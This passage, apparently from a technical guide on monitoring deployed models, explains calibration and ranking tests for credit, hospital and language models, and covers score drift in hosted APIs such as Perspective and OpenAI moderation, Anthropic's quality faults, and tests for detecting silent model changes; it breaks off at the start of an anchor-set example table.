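Arnold and colleagues test whether the PITs are evenly spread, not whether their distribution has changed. Their test can therefore detect a model that was wrong from the start, and it should not raise an alarm just because a poor model becomes well calibrated. Each bet uses a curve fitted to the earlier PITs. In simulations with 360 forecasts, the test had similar power to standard tests when the analyst could stop as soon as the total crossed the threshold.

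They applied it to forecasts for 22 German weather stations. For wind speeds in Schwerin, the total passed 10 million at the end of 2011 and was close to 0 when the data ended in 2014. The forecasts had been biased throughout, but the bias changed direction at the end of 2011, so bets based on the old pattern lost money. Over the whole period the two biases largely cancelled out, so a chart of all the PITs looked almost even. A bank using such a test should act when the total crosses the threshold and not treat a later fall as a sign that the forecasts have improved.

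### Tracking the cost of errors

Podkopaev and Ramdas monitor a model's risk, meaning its average loss on any measure with fixed limits, such as the error rate or the Brier score. They calculate an upper bound for the risk on held-out data from before deployment and a lower bound for the risk since then. The lower bound stays valid however often they update it. They raise an alarm only if it exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. The method allows the data to drift and ignores changes that do little harm. In one test, they applied three kinds of distortion to the images given to a network that reads handwritten digits. Only moving the digits within the image consistently raised the network's error rate by more than the tolerance of 10 percentage points.

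When the data drift, the method tracks the average risk since deployment, so a long good record can hide a recent failure. Suppose a model has an error rate of 10% for 10,000 cases and then 30%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the true average would take another 3,333 cases to reach the 15% limit. Starting a new test at every point avoids this but weakens the guarantee. At the 5% level, the average time to a false alarm is then guaranteed only to be at least 20 checks.

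The choice of loss function also matters. With the Brier score, a tolerance of 0.05 would allow default rates in the loan book to double, and no tolerance could distinguish flattened rates from the harmless move into the middle grade. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin et al. (2025) argue that hospitals should test separately for changes in the data and for loss of performance. For the second test, hospitals also need a performance measure that does not depend on the mix of cases.

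### Sequential tests of ranking

A sequential test for the AUC is harder to build, because each new case forms pairs with all the earlier ones and the steps are no longer independent. Cai, Hu and Li (2026), in *Asymptotic Anytime-Valid Inference for U-statistics*, solve this problem for a family of averages over pairs. The AUC is not among their examples, which include the Gini mean difference, a measure of spread unrelated to the Gini coefficient that bankers use. Their method could cover the share of all pairs that contain one default and one sound loan in the right order. That share equals 2b(1 − b) × AUC, where b is the base rate, so a bank would still have to separate a change in ranking from a change in the base rate.

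A simpler way would be to match each new default with one sound loan, use each loan only once and score the pair 1, ½ or 0 as usual. The average score estimates the AUC, and because every score lies between 0 and 1, Podkopaev and Ramdas's bounds apply. For the loan book at launch, 550 such pairs give a standard error of about 0.015, compared with 0.011 from all 5.2 million pairs. This loss of precision is roughly equivalent to losing half the defaults, which is reasonable for a test that the bank can check at any time.

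Even a valid test of the AUC would react to harmless changes in case mix. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, simulated loan books in which the spread of scores rose and fell while the relationship between scores and outcomes stayed the same. An AUC chart with the usual industry thresholds raised an alarm in at least 99.75% of runs, and the PSI did in every run.

Xu therefore tests the calibration slope. Given the number of defaults in a month, the probability that particular loans defaulted depends on the slope but not on the overall level of risk. Suppose exactly one of two loans with PDs of 2% and 15% defaults. If the PDs are right, the chance that it is the riskier loan is 90%. If default rates double, the chance is 91%, but if the slope flattens, it falls to 69%. Xu multiplies the evidence from successive months and raises an alarm when the product reaches 20. A recession that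 shifts every borrower's log-odds equally does not affect the test, so the test avoids much of the trouble that clustered defaults cause for tests of PDs. A shock to one region or industry could still affect it.

Xu applied the method to early repayments on Freddie Mac mortgages. In data from 2016 to 2025, the test of the overall level raised an alarm in January 2018, both for a model retrained every year and for one left unchanged since 2015. The slope test raised no alarm for either model, which suggests recalibrating them rather than redeveloping them. A more sensitive rule, which looks for any change in the slope, detected a fall for the unchanged model in April 2018, but the slope stayed within Xu's tolerance.

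The slope test can be slow. In simulations where the slope fell from 1 to 0.55, a version designed to detect later changes had a median delay of 45 months. The test also measures something slightly different from ranking. Doubling every predicted log-odds halves the slope but doesn't change the order of the loans. Recalibration can also bring the slope back to 1 without restoring the ranking, so a bank that recalibrates should also keep running the slope test on the original scores.

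## Probabilities given by general-purpose language models

The monitoring methods for banks and hospitals use scores from models built to produce them. A general-purpose language model produces text instead. It is trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and many organisations then use the same model for many tasks. To check its calibration or ranking quality, an analyst must first choose how to get a probability from it, and this choice can change the result for the same model and cases.

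### Three ways to get a probability

One way to get a probability from a general-purpose language model is to read its token probabilities. Suppose a prompt asks whether a person earns more than $50,000 and offers the answers A (yes) and B (no). If the model gives the token "A" a probability of 54% and "B" 18%, the estimated chance of a high income is 54 / (54 + 18), or 75%. Models tend to favour particular positions in a list of options, so *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) averages the results of asking each question with the options in both orders. Many commercial providers do not give users access to token probabilities.

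Another way is to ask the model for a number, with a question such as "What is the probability that this person's income is above $50,000?" This works with any model, but the number is generated text and may not match the token probabilities.

The analyst can also ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and count how often the model gives each answer. If 8 out of 10 answers are "yes", the estimate is 80%. This takes ten model calls instead of one, and ten yes/no answers allow only 11 different estimates. When the true share is 80%, the standard error is about 13 percentage points. The estimate also measures consistency rather than correctness, so a model that makes the same mistake every time yields an estimate of 100% for a wrong answer.

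### Ranking cases and ranking answers

Analysts use the AUC to measure two forms of ranking quality, and a model can have one without the other. A lender wants a model to rank risky applicants above safe ones, while someone who asks factual questions wants the model to be more confident when its answer is right.

Suppose a model gives half the applicants a 20% risk of default and the other half 80%, and both figures are correct. The AUC for ranking applicants is 0.80. If the model has to answer "default" or "no default" for each applicant, it is 80% confident every time, and 80% of its answers are right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones is 0.5.

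*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about any model that always gives its overall accuracy as its confidence. *CALIBER* (2026) therefore reports the AUC alongside calibration measures and calls the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones "failure prediction".

### Post-training and the census tasks

After the initial training on large amounts of text, developers put a model through post-training, which includes instruction tuning, to make it follow requests and give answers that people prefer. Post-training can make calibration worse. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, from 2023, plots the model's token probabilities against its accuracy on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 afterwards. A likely reason is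 that the initial training rewards probabilities that match how often each token occurs, while post-training rewards preferred answers. The plots don't show whether post-training also changed the ranking quality.

As in the audit of LendingClub loans, the ECE is the average gap between predicted and observed rates across bins of predictions, weighted by each bin's share of cases.

Cruz and colleagues tested the calibration and ranking quality of 17 models, including eight pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, on data from a US Census Bureau survey. The main task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 from ten facts, such as age and place of birth, and the test covered 160,000 people. Other tasks concerned employment, changes of address, travel time to work and public health insurance. No model could predict these outcomes with certainty, so a well-calibrated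 one had to give many middling probabilities. The next table shows results from token probabilities before and after instruction tuning.

| Model | Income: AUC | Income: ECE | Employment: AUC | Employment: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.86 → 0.86 | 0.20 → 0.27 | 0.82 → 0.85 | 0.25 → 0.17 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.85 → 0.85 | 0.17 → 0.21 | 0.86 → 0.60 | 0.21 → 0.38 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.83 → 0.86 | 0.17 → 0.16 | 0.81 → 0.82 | 0.30 → 0.22 |
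| Yi 34B | 0.85 → 0.86 | 0.25 → 0.19 | 0.70 → 0.79 | 0.08 → 0.14 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.81 → 0.85 | 0.25 → 0.32 | 0.76 → 0.79 | 0.34 → 0.07 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 → 0.83 | 0.20 → 0.21 | 0.76 → 0.72 | 0.26 → 0.35 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.76 → 0.84 | 0.24 → 0.61 | 0.65 → 0.59 | 0.15 → 0.36 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.62 → 0.73 | 0.14 → 0.63 | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.01 → 0.38 |

On the income task, instruction tuning never lowered the AUC, but it raised the calibration error of six of the eight models. Base models were too cautious and gave most people a probability near 0.5, while the tuned versions often gave probabilities near 0 or 1. With tuning, Llama 3 70B's average confidence went from 7 percentage points below its accuracy to 22 points above it. Its ECE rose only from 0.20 to 0.27 because ECE does not distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence.

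For comparison, Cruz and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to data from 1.5 million other people in the survey. It had an AUC of 0.79 and an ECE of 0.03. Most of the language models ranked people better than this regression without any examples of the task, but all of them were much worse calibrated. A boosted-tree model trained on the same data as the regression had a higher AUC (0.90) and a lower ECE (0.00) than every language model.

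Cruz and colleagues write that the other tasks broadly repeat the pattern of higher AUC and worse calibration, but the employment results are more mixed. Instruction tuning raised AUC for four models and lowered it for the other four, and Mixtral 8x22B's AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.60. An analyst therefore can't assume that post-training damages only calibration, which recalibration could repair.

Before tuning, the smallest model, Gemma 2B, had the lowest calibration error on the employment task, 0.01, but its AUC was only 0.63. Base models' scores cluster near 50%, and nearly half the people in the data had jobs, so a model could be well calibrated on this task even if its scores did little to separate people with jobs from people without them.

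### Wording, round numbers and new tasks

Most of the tuned models became better calibrated when Cruz and colleagues asked for a numerical probability instead of a multiple-choice answer. On the income task, the ECE of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, fell from 0.24 to 0.05, and its AUC fell slightly, from 0.85 to 0.83. On the employment task, the ECE of the tuned Mixtral 8x22B fell from 0.38 to 0.06, and its AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.87. The model evidently had the information it needed to rank people by their chance of having a job, but the multiple-choice format did not elicit it. An organisation that rewrites a prompt should therefore test calibration and ranking quality again, as it would after replacing a model.

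Numeric answers also tend to fall on a few values. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the resulting ties explain why the AUC usually dropped on four of the five tasks. Merging two grades in the loan example had the same effect. If staff can review 500 cases and the model gives 900 the same top score, the scores don't help them choose among the 900.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when rating their own answers, give almost the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. On questions where this stated confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones, simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activations had AUCs of 0.6 to 0.8. Token probabilities also separated the answers substantially better than stated confidence did.

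This is consistent with the census results, because the two studies tested different abilities. The census prompts were about another person's income or job, where the facts given point to a range of probabilities. A model can estimate those probabilities well and still give useless figures for its confidence in its own answers.

Good calibration on one task is also weak evidence of good calibration on another. With numeric prompts, GPT-4o mini's ECE was 0.05 for income but 0.23 for employment and 0.22 for changes of address. Its AUC on changes of address was 0.49, no better than chance. At least one model was well calibrated on every task, but not always the same one. Cruz and colleagues conclude that users will probably always need some labelled data for their own task, which weakens one of the main attractions of using a language model.

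Calibration can also vary between groups within a task. The tuned versions of Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B gave Black people scores that were on average 0.17 and 0.13 lower, respectively, than those of Asian people with the same true chance of a high income. Most of the other models had much smaller gaps. An overall calibration curve averages over these differences, so a lender would need a separate curve for each group to see them.

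Newer models' calibration still varies with the kind of question. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and asked for a confidence with each answer. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about spatial reasoning and wording but slightly underconfident about the unknowable facts. Nearly all its stated confidences were either close to 25%, the chance of guessing correctly among four options, or between 80% and 100%.

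Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, compared with 0.367 for Flash-Lite. ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also rewards ranking quality and accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored 0.143 by giving 82.7% as its confidence every time. Its actual score was lower, which shows that its confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Some of that separation may only reflect the mix of easy arithmetic and unknowable facts, but there is no AUC within each category to check this.

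### Useful ranking with poor probabilities

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration and ranking quality of ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra in mathematics. They had the model choose 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling, and give a probability for each. They removed 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or because the statement was faulty. The model then worked on the problems for about three weeks and settled 9 of the remaining 87, with proofs checked by computer.

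| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The stated probabilities add up to about 54 solutions, six times the actual number, and the ECE was 0.513. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from a constant forecast of 50%. But the AUC was 0.714, and mathematicians who tried only the 17 problems with a stated chance of at least 75% would have got 4 of the 9 solutions by attempting about a fifth of the problems.

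The evidence for the ranking is much weaker than for the overconfidence. With nine successes, the AUC has a standard error of about 0.10, so its true value could plausibly be from 0.52 to 0.91. Even that range assumes the problems were independent, but one argument settled two of them and another settled three. However, the model listed only problems with a stated chance of at least 50%, which may have lowered the AUC, as happens when a bank sees outcomes only for the applicants it accepted.

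Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often treated a plausible first step as a nearly complete proof. Its one 90% forecast failed because the argument depended on inequalities that the model could not prove. This suggests that the ranking could be useful because the model identified problems with a promising structure, and that the probabilities were far too high because it underestimated the remaining work.

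### Accuracy and calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of very difficult questions in many subjects, created by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Its organisers publish each model's accuracy (the share of answers that are right) and a calibration error based on the confidence the model states with its answers, so HLE is a convenient record of how both have changed. It does not measure ranking quality, which would require comparing the model's confidence on right and wrong answers, as the AUC does. A model with 46% accuracy could have almost any AUC.

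The calibration error here is the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy in each bin. Squaring the gaps makes large ones count for more than they do in the ECE. If a model always gave the same confidence, the error would be the difference between that confidence and its accuracy. In the first results from *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o had an accuracy of 3.3% and an error of 92.5 points. A model with the same accuracy that gave a confidence of about 96% for every answer would have the same error.

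The table adds later results from two leaderboards, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (August 2025) and Scale Labs' current *Humanity's Last Exam*. An encyclopedia article of the same title, *Humanity's Last Exam*, names the models that Scale listed in May 2026. The last column shows the error each model would have had if it had always claimed 96% confidence.

| Results | Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 96% sure |
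|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | GPT-4o | 3.3% | 92.5 | 93 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | 9.4% | 81.8 | 87 |
| August 2025 | Most accurate model | 25.3% | 50 | 71 |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 60 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 52 |
| May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 50 |
| Current | Second most accurate model | 46.5% | 20 | 50 |
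| Current | Most accurate model | 54.8% | 39 | 41 |

Calibration errors have roughly halved since January 2025, but much of the fall comes from higher accuracy. An overconfident model's error falls when it answers more questions correctly, even if its confidence doesn't change. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and the most accurate current model have about the errors they would have if they were nearly certain of every answer. The second most accurate model was clearly less confident than that. Its error was 20, so its average confidence was at most 20 points above its accuracy, or no more than about 67%. It was almost exactly as accurate as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so better calibration does not simply follow from higher accuracy.

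Accuracy has since risen further on HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions released in September 2026, where Claude Fable 5.2 answered 80.2% correctly. At that accuracy, a model that always stated 96% confidence would have a calibration error of only 16 percentage points. As accuracy rises, a low error will therefore be weaker evidence that a model recognises its own mistakes.

Faulty questions also affect the results. The organisers accepted a question only if leading models failed it, and a question with a wrong official answer easily passes that filter. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked all 2,500 questions, corrected 1,143 and could not determine whether another 689 were sound. On the text questions in the revised set, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 33.4% to 43.3% and its calibration error fell from 45 to 36. On the questions whose wording or official answer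 had changed, its accuracy rose from 14.4% to 52.5% and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28. Much of the model's apparent overconfidence on those questions came from correct answers that had been marked wrong. Label errors can similarly mislead anyone monitoring a deployed model.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1's calibration error on text questions as 81.8 in its first version and 73 in a later revision, although the model's accuracy barely changed. Differences of a few points in this error between models therefore mean little.

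Phan and colleagues describe high calibration error as a sign that a model hallucinates, or makes up false answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) objects that a model could answer every question falsely and still have no calibration error if it gave each answer 0% confidence. In practice, models with high calibration error on HLE do give many wrong answers confidently. But the objection shows why calibration error should be reported next to accuracy, as it is on HLE, and why neither can replace the AUC.

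### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is a common way to correct probabilities that are too extreme or too cautious. A language model calculates a number called a logit for each possible answer and converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every logit by the same number T, the temperature:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

where z_k is the logit of answer k and the sum covers all the answers. A T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and a T below 1 pushes them further apart. The analyst chooses the T that gives the best fit on cases with known outcomes. Someone who has only the probabilities can get the same result by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1.

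For a yes/no question, this divides the log-odds by T. With T = 2, odds of 19 to 1 become about 4.4 to 1, so a probability of 95% becomes 81%. The adjusted probability always rises with the original one, so the ranking of the cases and the AUC stay the same. When scores average the results from two orders of the options, as in the census study, applying the temperature to the average preserves the ranking, but applying it to each result before averaging may change it.

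In the terms used for hospital models, temperature scaling corrects the calibration slope but leaves the intercept at 0, so it cannot move a probability across 50%. All of ChatGPT's forecasts for the 87 conjectures were at least 50%, so no temperature could lower them to the actual success rate of about 10%. Subtracting about 2.8 from every log-odds would reduce the expected number of solutions from 54 to about 9 while leaving the AUC at 0.714.

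Rare events cause a similar problem. In the loan example, a temperature of 2 would turn PDs of 2%, 5% and 15% into 12.5%, 18.7% and 29.6%, and predicted defaults would rise from 550 to about 1,780. A bank whose PDs were too spread out would need to adjust the intercept and the slope together.

With more than two possible answers, temperature scaling can change which question has the more confident answer. Suppose a model answers two questions with four options each:

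| | Probabilities of the four options | Confidence before | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 90%, 10%, almost 0, almost 0 | 90% | 75% |
| Question 2 | 91%, 3%, 3%, 3% | 91% | 65% |

Question 2 starts with the higher confidence and ends with the lower. A higher temperature gives more weight to unlikely answers, and question 2 has three of these, while question 1 has only one. The most likely answer to each question stays the same, so accuracy does not change. But the AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones can go up or down. A ranking of cases by the probability of one category out of several can also get better or worse.

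An analyst who wants to keep the ranking of answers can instead adjust the final confidence, using whether each answer was right or wrong as the outcome. Any strictly increasing correction leaves the AUC unchanged. It also preserves ties, so it can't separate right answers from wrong ones when a model gives 95% for nearly all of them.

A temperature is specific to the data it was fitted on. The base version of Llama 3 70B was underconfident on the income task and would need a temperature below 1, while the tuned version was overconfident and would need one above 1. An organisation would have to fit a new temperature for each task and prompt, and check it again if the provider changed the model.

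## Hosted models that change under the same name

When an organisation rents a language model, the provider can change the model while the organisation's cases stay the same. The organisation sends each case through an API to a model it identifies by name. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, list what can change behind that name: the model's weights, its standing instructions, the filters on its answers, and the software and hardware that run it.

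A hosted model is in one way easier to monitor than a loan book, because the organisation can keep a set of cases with known answers and score them again at any time without waiting for labels. But a badly chosen set can lead to the wrong diagnosis, as happened in a 2023 dispute about a test that used prime numbers.

### The prime-number dispute

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In one test, the models had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime, with instructions to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had got worse.

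Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. They gave the same versions 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. They concluded that each model's default answer had flipped and that all four versions were guessing.

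Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites to their own test. GPT-4's accuracy on the 1,000 numbers fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, when it answered "composite" for 98.7% of them (49.9% + 48.8%, which the revised paper misprints as 99.7%). The table gives these results as counts. The March row assumes that accuracy on the primes was still 97.6%, as in the first version of the paper.

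| GPT-4 version | Primes called prime | Composites called composite | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 488 of 500 | 352 of 500 | 84.0% |
| June | 12 of 500 | 499 of 500 | 51.1% |

By these figures, the March version did better than guessing. The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes above 30, to rule out shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Only about 5% of composites between 1,000 and 20,000 are that hard, so a test with ordinary composites would have been much easier.

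Suppose a model gives each number a hidden score for how likely it is to be prime, and answers "prime" when the score is above a cut-off. Raising the cut-off changes some answers from "prime" to "composite", for both primes and composites. On the all-prime test, every such change is an error, so a higher cut-off looks the same as a loss of ability.

Adding composites reveals the flipped default, but the resulting accuracy may still not show how much ranking quality is left. A model that ranked every prime above every composite, but with a cut-off so high that only 12 primes passed, would score 51.2% on the 1,000 numbers. A model that called a random 2.4% of them prime would score 50.0% on average. The June version scored 51.1%. Of its 13 "prime" answers, 12 were right, which would happen by luck only about once in 600 tries, so some ability remained. To measure how much, an analyst would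 need a probability for each number, for example from the token probabilities, to calculate the AUC.

Along with the change in cut-off, GPT-4's average answer shrank from 821 characters to 4, because the June version left out the working. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the working had helped much, since the March version listed possible divisors without dividing by them. They distinguish a model's capabilities, which come mostly from its expensive initial training, from its behaviour, which cheaper and more frequent fine-tuning can change. The distinction matters to a company whose prompts have stopped working, because a new prompt may bring back a suppressed ability.

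In another of the paper's tests, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Chen and colleagues point to quotation marks that the June version added around the code. This failure affects neither calibration nor ranking. An answer that the deployer's software cannot read provides no score to check, so a monitor should count unreadable answers separately.

### Toxicity and moderation scores

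Software that acts on scores usually has a fixed cut-off, which can become wrong when the provider updates the model. Perspective is a free service that scores how likely a comment is to come across as rude or disrespectful. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored about 99,000 text fragments that Perspective had scored by September 2020 (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). The number above 0.5, the usual cut-off for toxic text, fell from 21,744 to 11,676. A website that removed everything above 0.5 would have removed 46% fewer of these texts.

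New cut-offs alone could not undo this update, because it also changed the order of the fragments. About 10,000 fragments fell from above 0.5 to below it, while 232 rose from below to above. Each of the 232 used to score lower than each of the 10,000 and now scores higher, so at least about 2.3 million pairs switched order.

The ranking may well have improved. The score for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the scores for several texts with disguised swear words rose sharply. But these are among the largest changes in the dataset, and without human labels for the other texts, it is impossible to tell whether the AUC went up.

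The changes also distorted published comparisons. HELM, a public benchmark of language models, kept each model's toxicity results from the date it was added. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of all 37 models in April 2023, the share of text rated toxic changed for 13 of them. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd, although its outputs were the same. The paper introducing UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, had compared it with older methods using scores copied from an earlier paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored every method, UDDIA's advantage shrank.

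Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmark maintainers rescore a fixed control set whenever they add a model, and rescore everything if the control results change. This will be impossible with Perspective once the service closes after December 31, 2026. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers no direct help with moving to a replacement. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) discusses what research loses with the service. Anyone who switches to another service and wants to translate an old cut-off into a new one will need to score the same texts with both before Perspective closes.

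OpenAI's free moderation service scores text and images in 13 categories of harm. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide says the company plans to keep upgrading the model, so policies that use the scores "may need recalibration over time", which means checking the cut-offs after every update. According to OpenAI's *Moderations* reference page, developers can request a dated version instead of the latest one. The most recent information sheet, OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), still describes the version from September 2024, so OpenAI has apparently not released a newer dated version.

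OpenAI said at launch that it had calibrated that model's scores to reflect the likelihood of a match (OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*). But the information sheet gives no calibration results. It reports only the area under the precision-recall curve, which ranges from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. This area measures ranking, but it also depends on the base rate, because precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. Suppose a cut-off catches 80% of harmful items and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Its precision is 90% if one item in ten is harmful and 45% if one in a hundred is. A deployer therefore cannot compare its own figure with OpenAI's unless the base rates in their data are similar.

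### Faults in the service

A provider can also make a model worse by accident. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported several such faults in 2025 and 2026. The 2025 dates come from status notices that Willison (2025) collected, and the 2026 dates come from LeadDev and The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool.

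| Dates | Fault | Affected |
|---|---|---|
| August 5 to September 4, 2025 | Bug that lowered output quality, with more impact from August 29 | A small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests |
| August 26 to September 5, 2025 | Separate bug that lowered output quality | Some Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 requests |
| March 4 to April 7, 2026 | Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | Claude Code |
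| March 26, 2026, fixed by April 20 | Earlier reasoning deleted at every turn | Claude Code sessions after an idle hour |
| April 16 to 20, 2026 | Instruction limiting text between tool calls to 25 words | Claude Code |

Anthropic had also reported a fault that affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours. Its incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), says that one of the bugs also affected Opus 3.

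A fault in a small percentage of requests can escape an evaluation and still annoy users. If a model answers 90% of test questions correctly and a fault then ruins 2% of requests, accuracy falls to 88.2%. On a test of 500 questions the standard error is 1.3 points, so the fall could easily be chance. But a programming job that takes 50 requests has a 64% chance of hitting the fault at least once.

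The 2026 faults got past Anthropic's checks in other ways. Before lowering the reasoning effort, Anthropic ran internal tests that found only slightly worse results on most tasks and much shorter waits. Users still noticed worse results, and Anthropic reversed the change. The second change was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour away, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn (Willison, 2026). A test without a long break would never trigger the bug. The three changes affected different users on different schedules, so users reported very different symptoms, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026).

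None of the 2026 changes affected the API or the model's weights. A company that ran its test cases through the API while its programmers used Claude Code would have found nothing wrong. To detect such changes, a company needs to test through the same product and settings that its staff use.

### Dated versions and their limits

An undated model name can point to a new version at any time. The simplest protection is to request a dated version, which the provider promises not to update. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared tests of ChatGPT-5 through the API in early October with another project's results from mid-August. The balance between helpful and harmful behaviour had reversed. Results for ChatGPT-4o were about the same in both rounds, so a difference in testing methods is a less likely explanation.

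Dated versions postpone a change only until they expire, but they let the deployer choose when to test for it. Requests to the same dated version may also be handled by different configurations. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent 69,600 identical requests to six OpenAI model names, four of them dated. They recorded the "system fingerprint", a code that OpenAI returned to identify the configuration that handled each request. Even the most stable dated version returned 37 different codes, and the most common one appeared in only 18.8% of its answers.

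The code cannot prove that nothing has changed, and OpenAI has since marked it as deprecated. Differing codes are also weak evidence that the models themselves were changing, since a code may differ only because another machine handled the request. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) tracked the outputs of 19 OpenAI endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider), including one of the same dated versions, and detected no changes.

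### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

Chauvin and colleagues' method needs only one letter of input. They send "x" to the model, ask for a single token in reply, and record the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, so they repeat the request several times in each of two periods. For each token they average the log-probabilities within each period, and then calculate

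S = average over tokens of |mean log-probability now − mean log-probability before|

A permutation test checks whether S is larger than chance would produce. It pools the requests, splits them at random into two groups many times and recalculates S each time. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an S at least as large as the original S.

The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for repeating a test of 100 algebra questions. Over more than four months, the team monitored 189 endpoints and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights anyone can download. No provider confirmed a specific change, so some may be false alarms, although the team set a high threshold.

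Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log-probabilities. Other methods need only the text of the model's answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) collects answers to the same prompts from an endpoint and from a trusted copy of the model, then compares the similarity of answers within each group with the similarity between the groups. With an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against various alterations. It found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models differed from the weights that Meta had released. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) makes text-based tests much cheaper by looking for prompts where two tokens are almost equally likely, so that even a small change in the model alters which one appears.

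Text-based tests can miss a real change or flag a model that hasn't changed. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the power of model equality testing stayed below 20% for smaller models when a provider stored the weights with less precision to save money. It also found that the same model could look different when providers ran it with different software. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) raises the risk that a dishonest provider could recognise the test prompts and send only those to the original model.

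All of these methods detect only whether something has changed. The probabilities that follow the letter "x" have no known relation to how well a model ranks complaints or medical records. An alarm therefore does not show whether the model has lost calibration or ranking quality, or even whether it has become worse or better. But the methods cost little to run, and an alarm is a reason to run a test that can show these things.

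### An anchor set with both kinds of answer

That test is an anchor set, a fixed set of inputs that the deployer scores repeatedly. It needs positive and negative cases with known labels, and scores as well as yes/no answers. In this invented example, a moderation model scores four harmful and four harmless messages and flags any that score above 0.5. The provider then releases one of two updates.

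| | Old model | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
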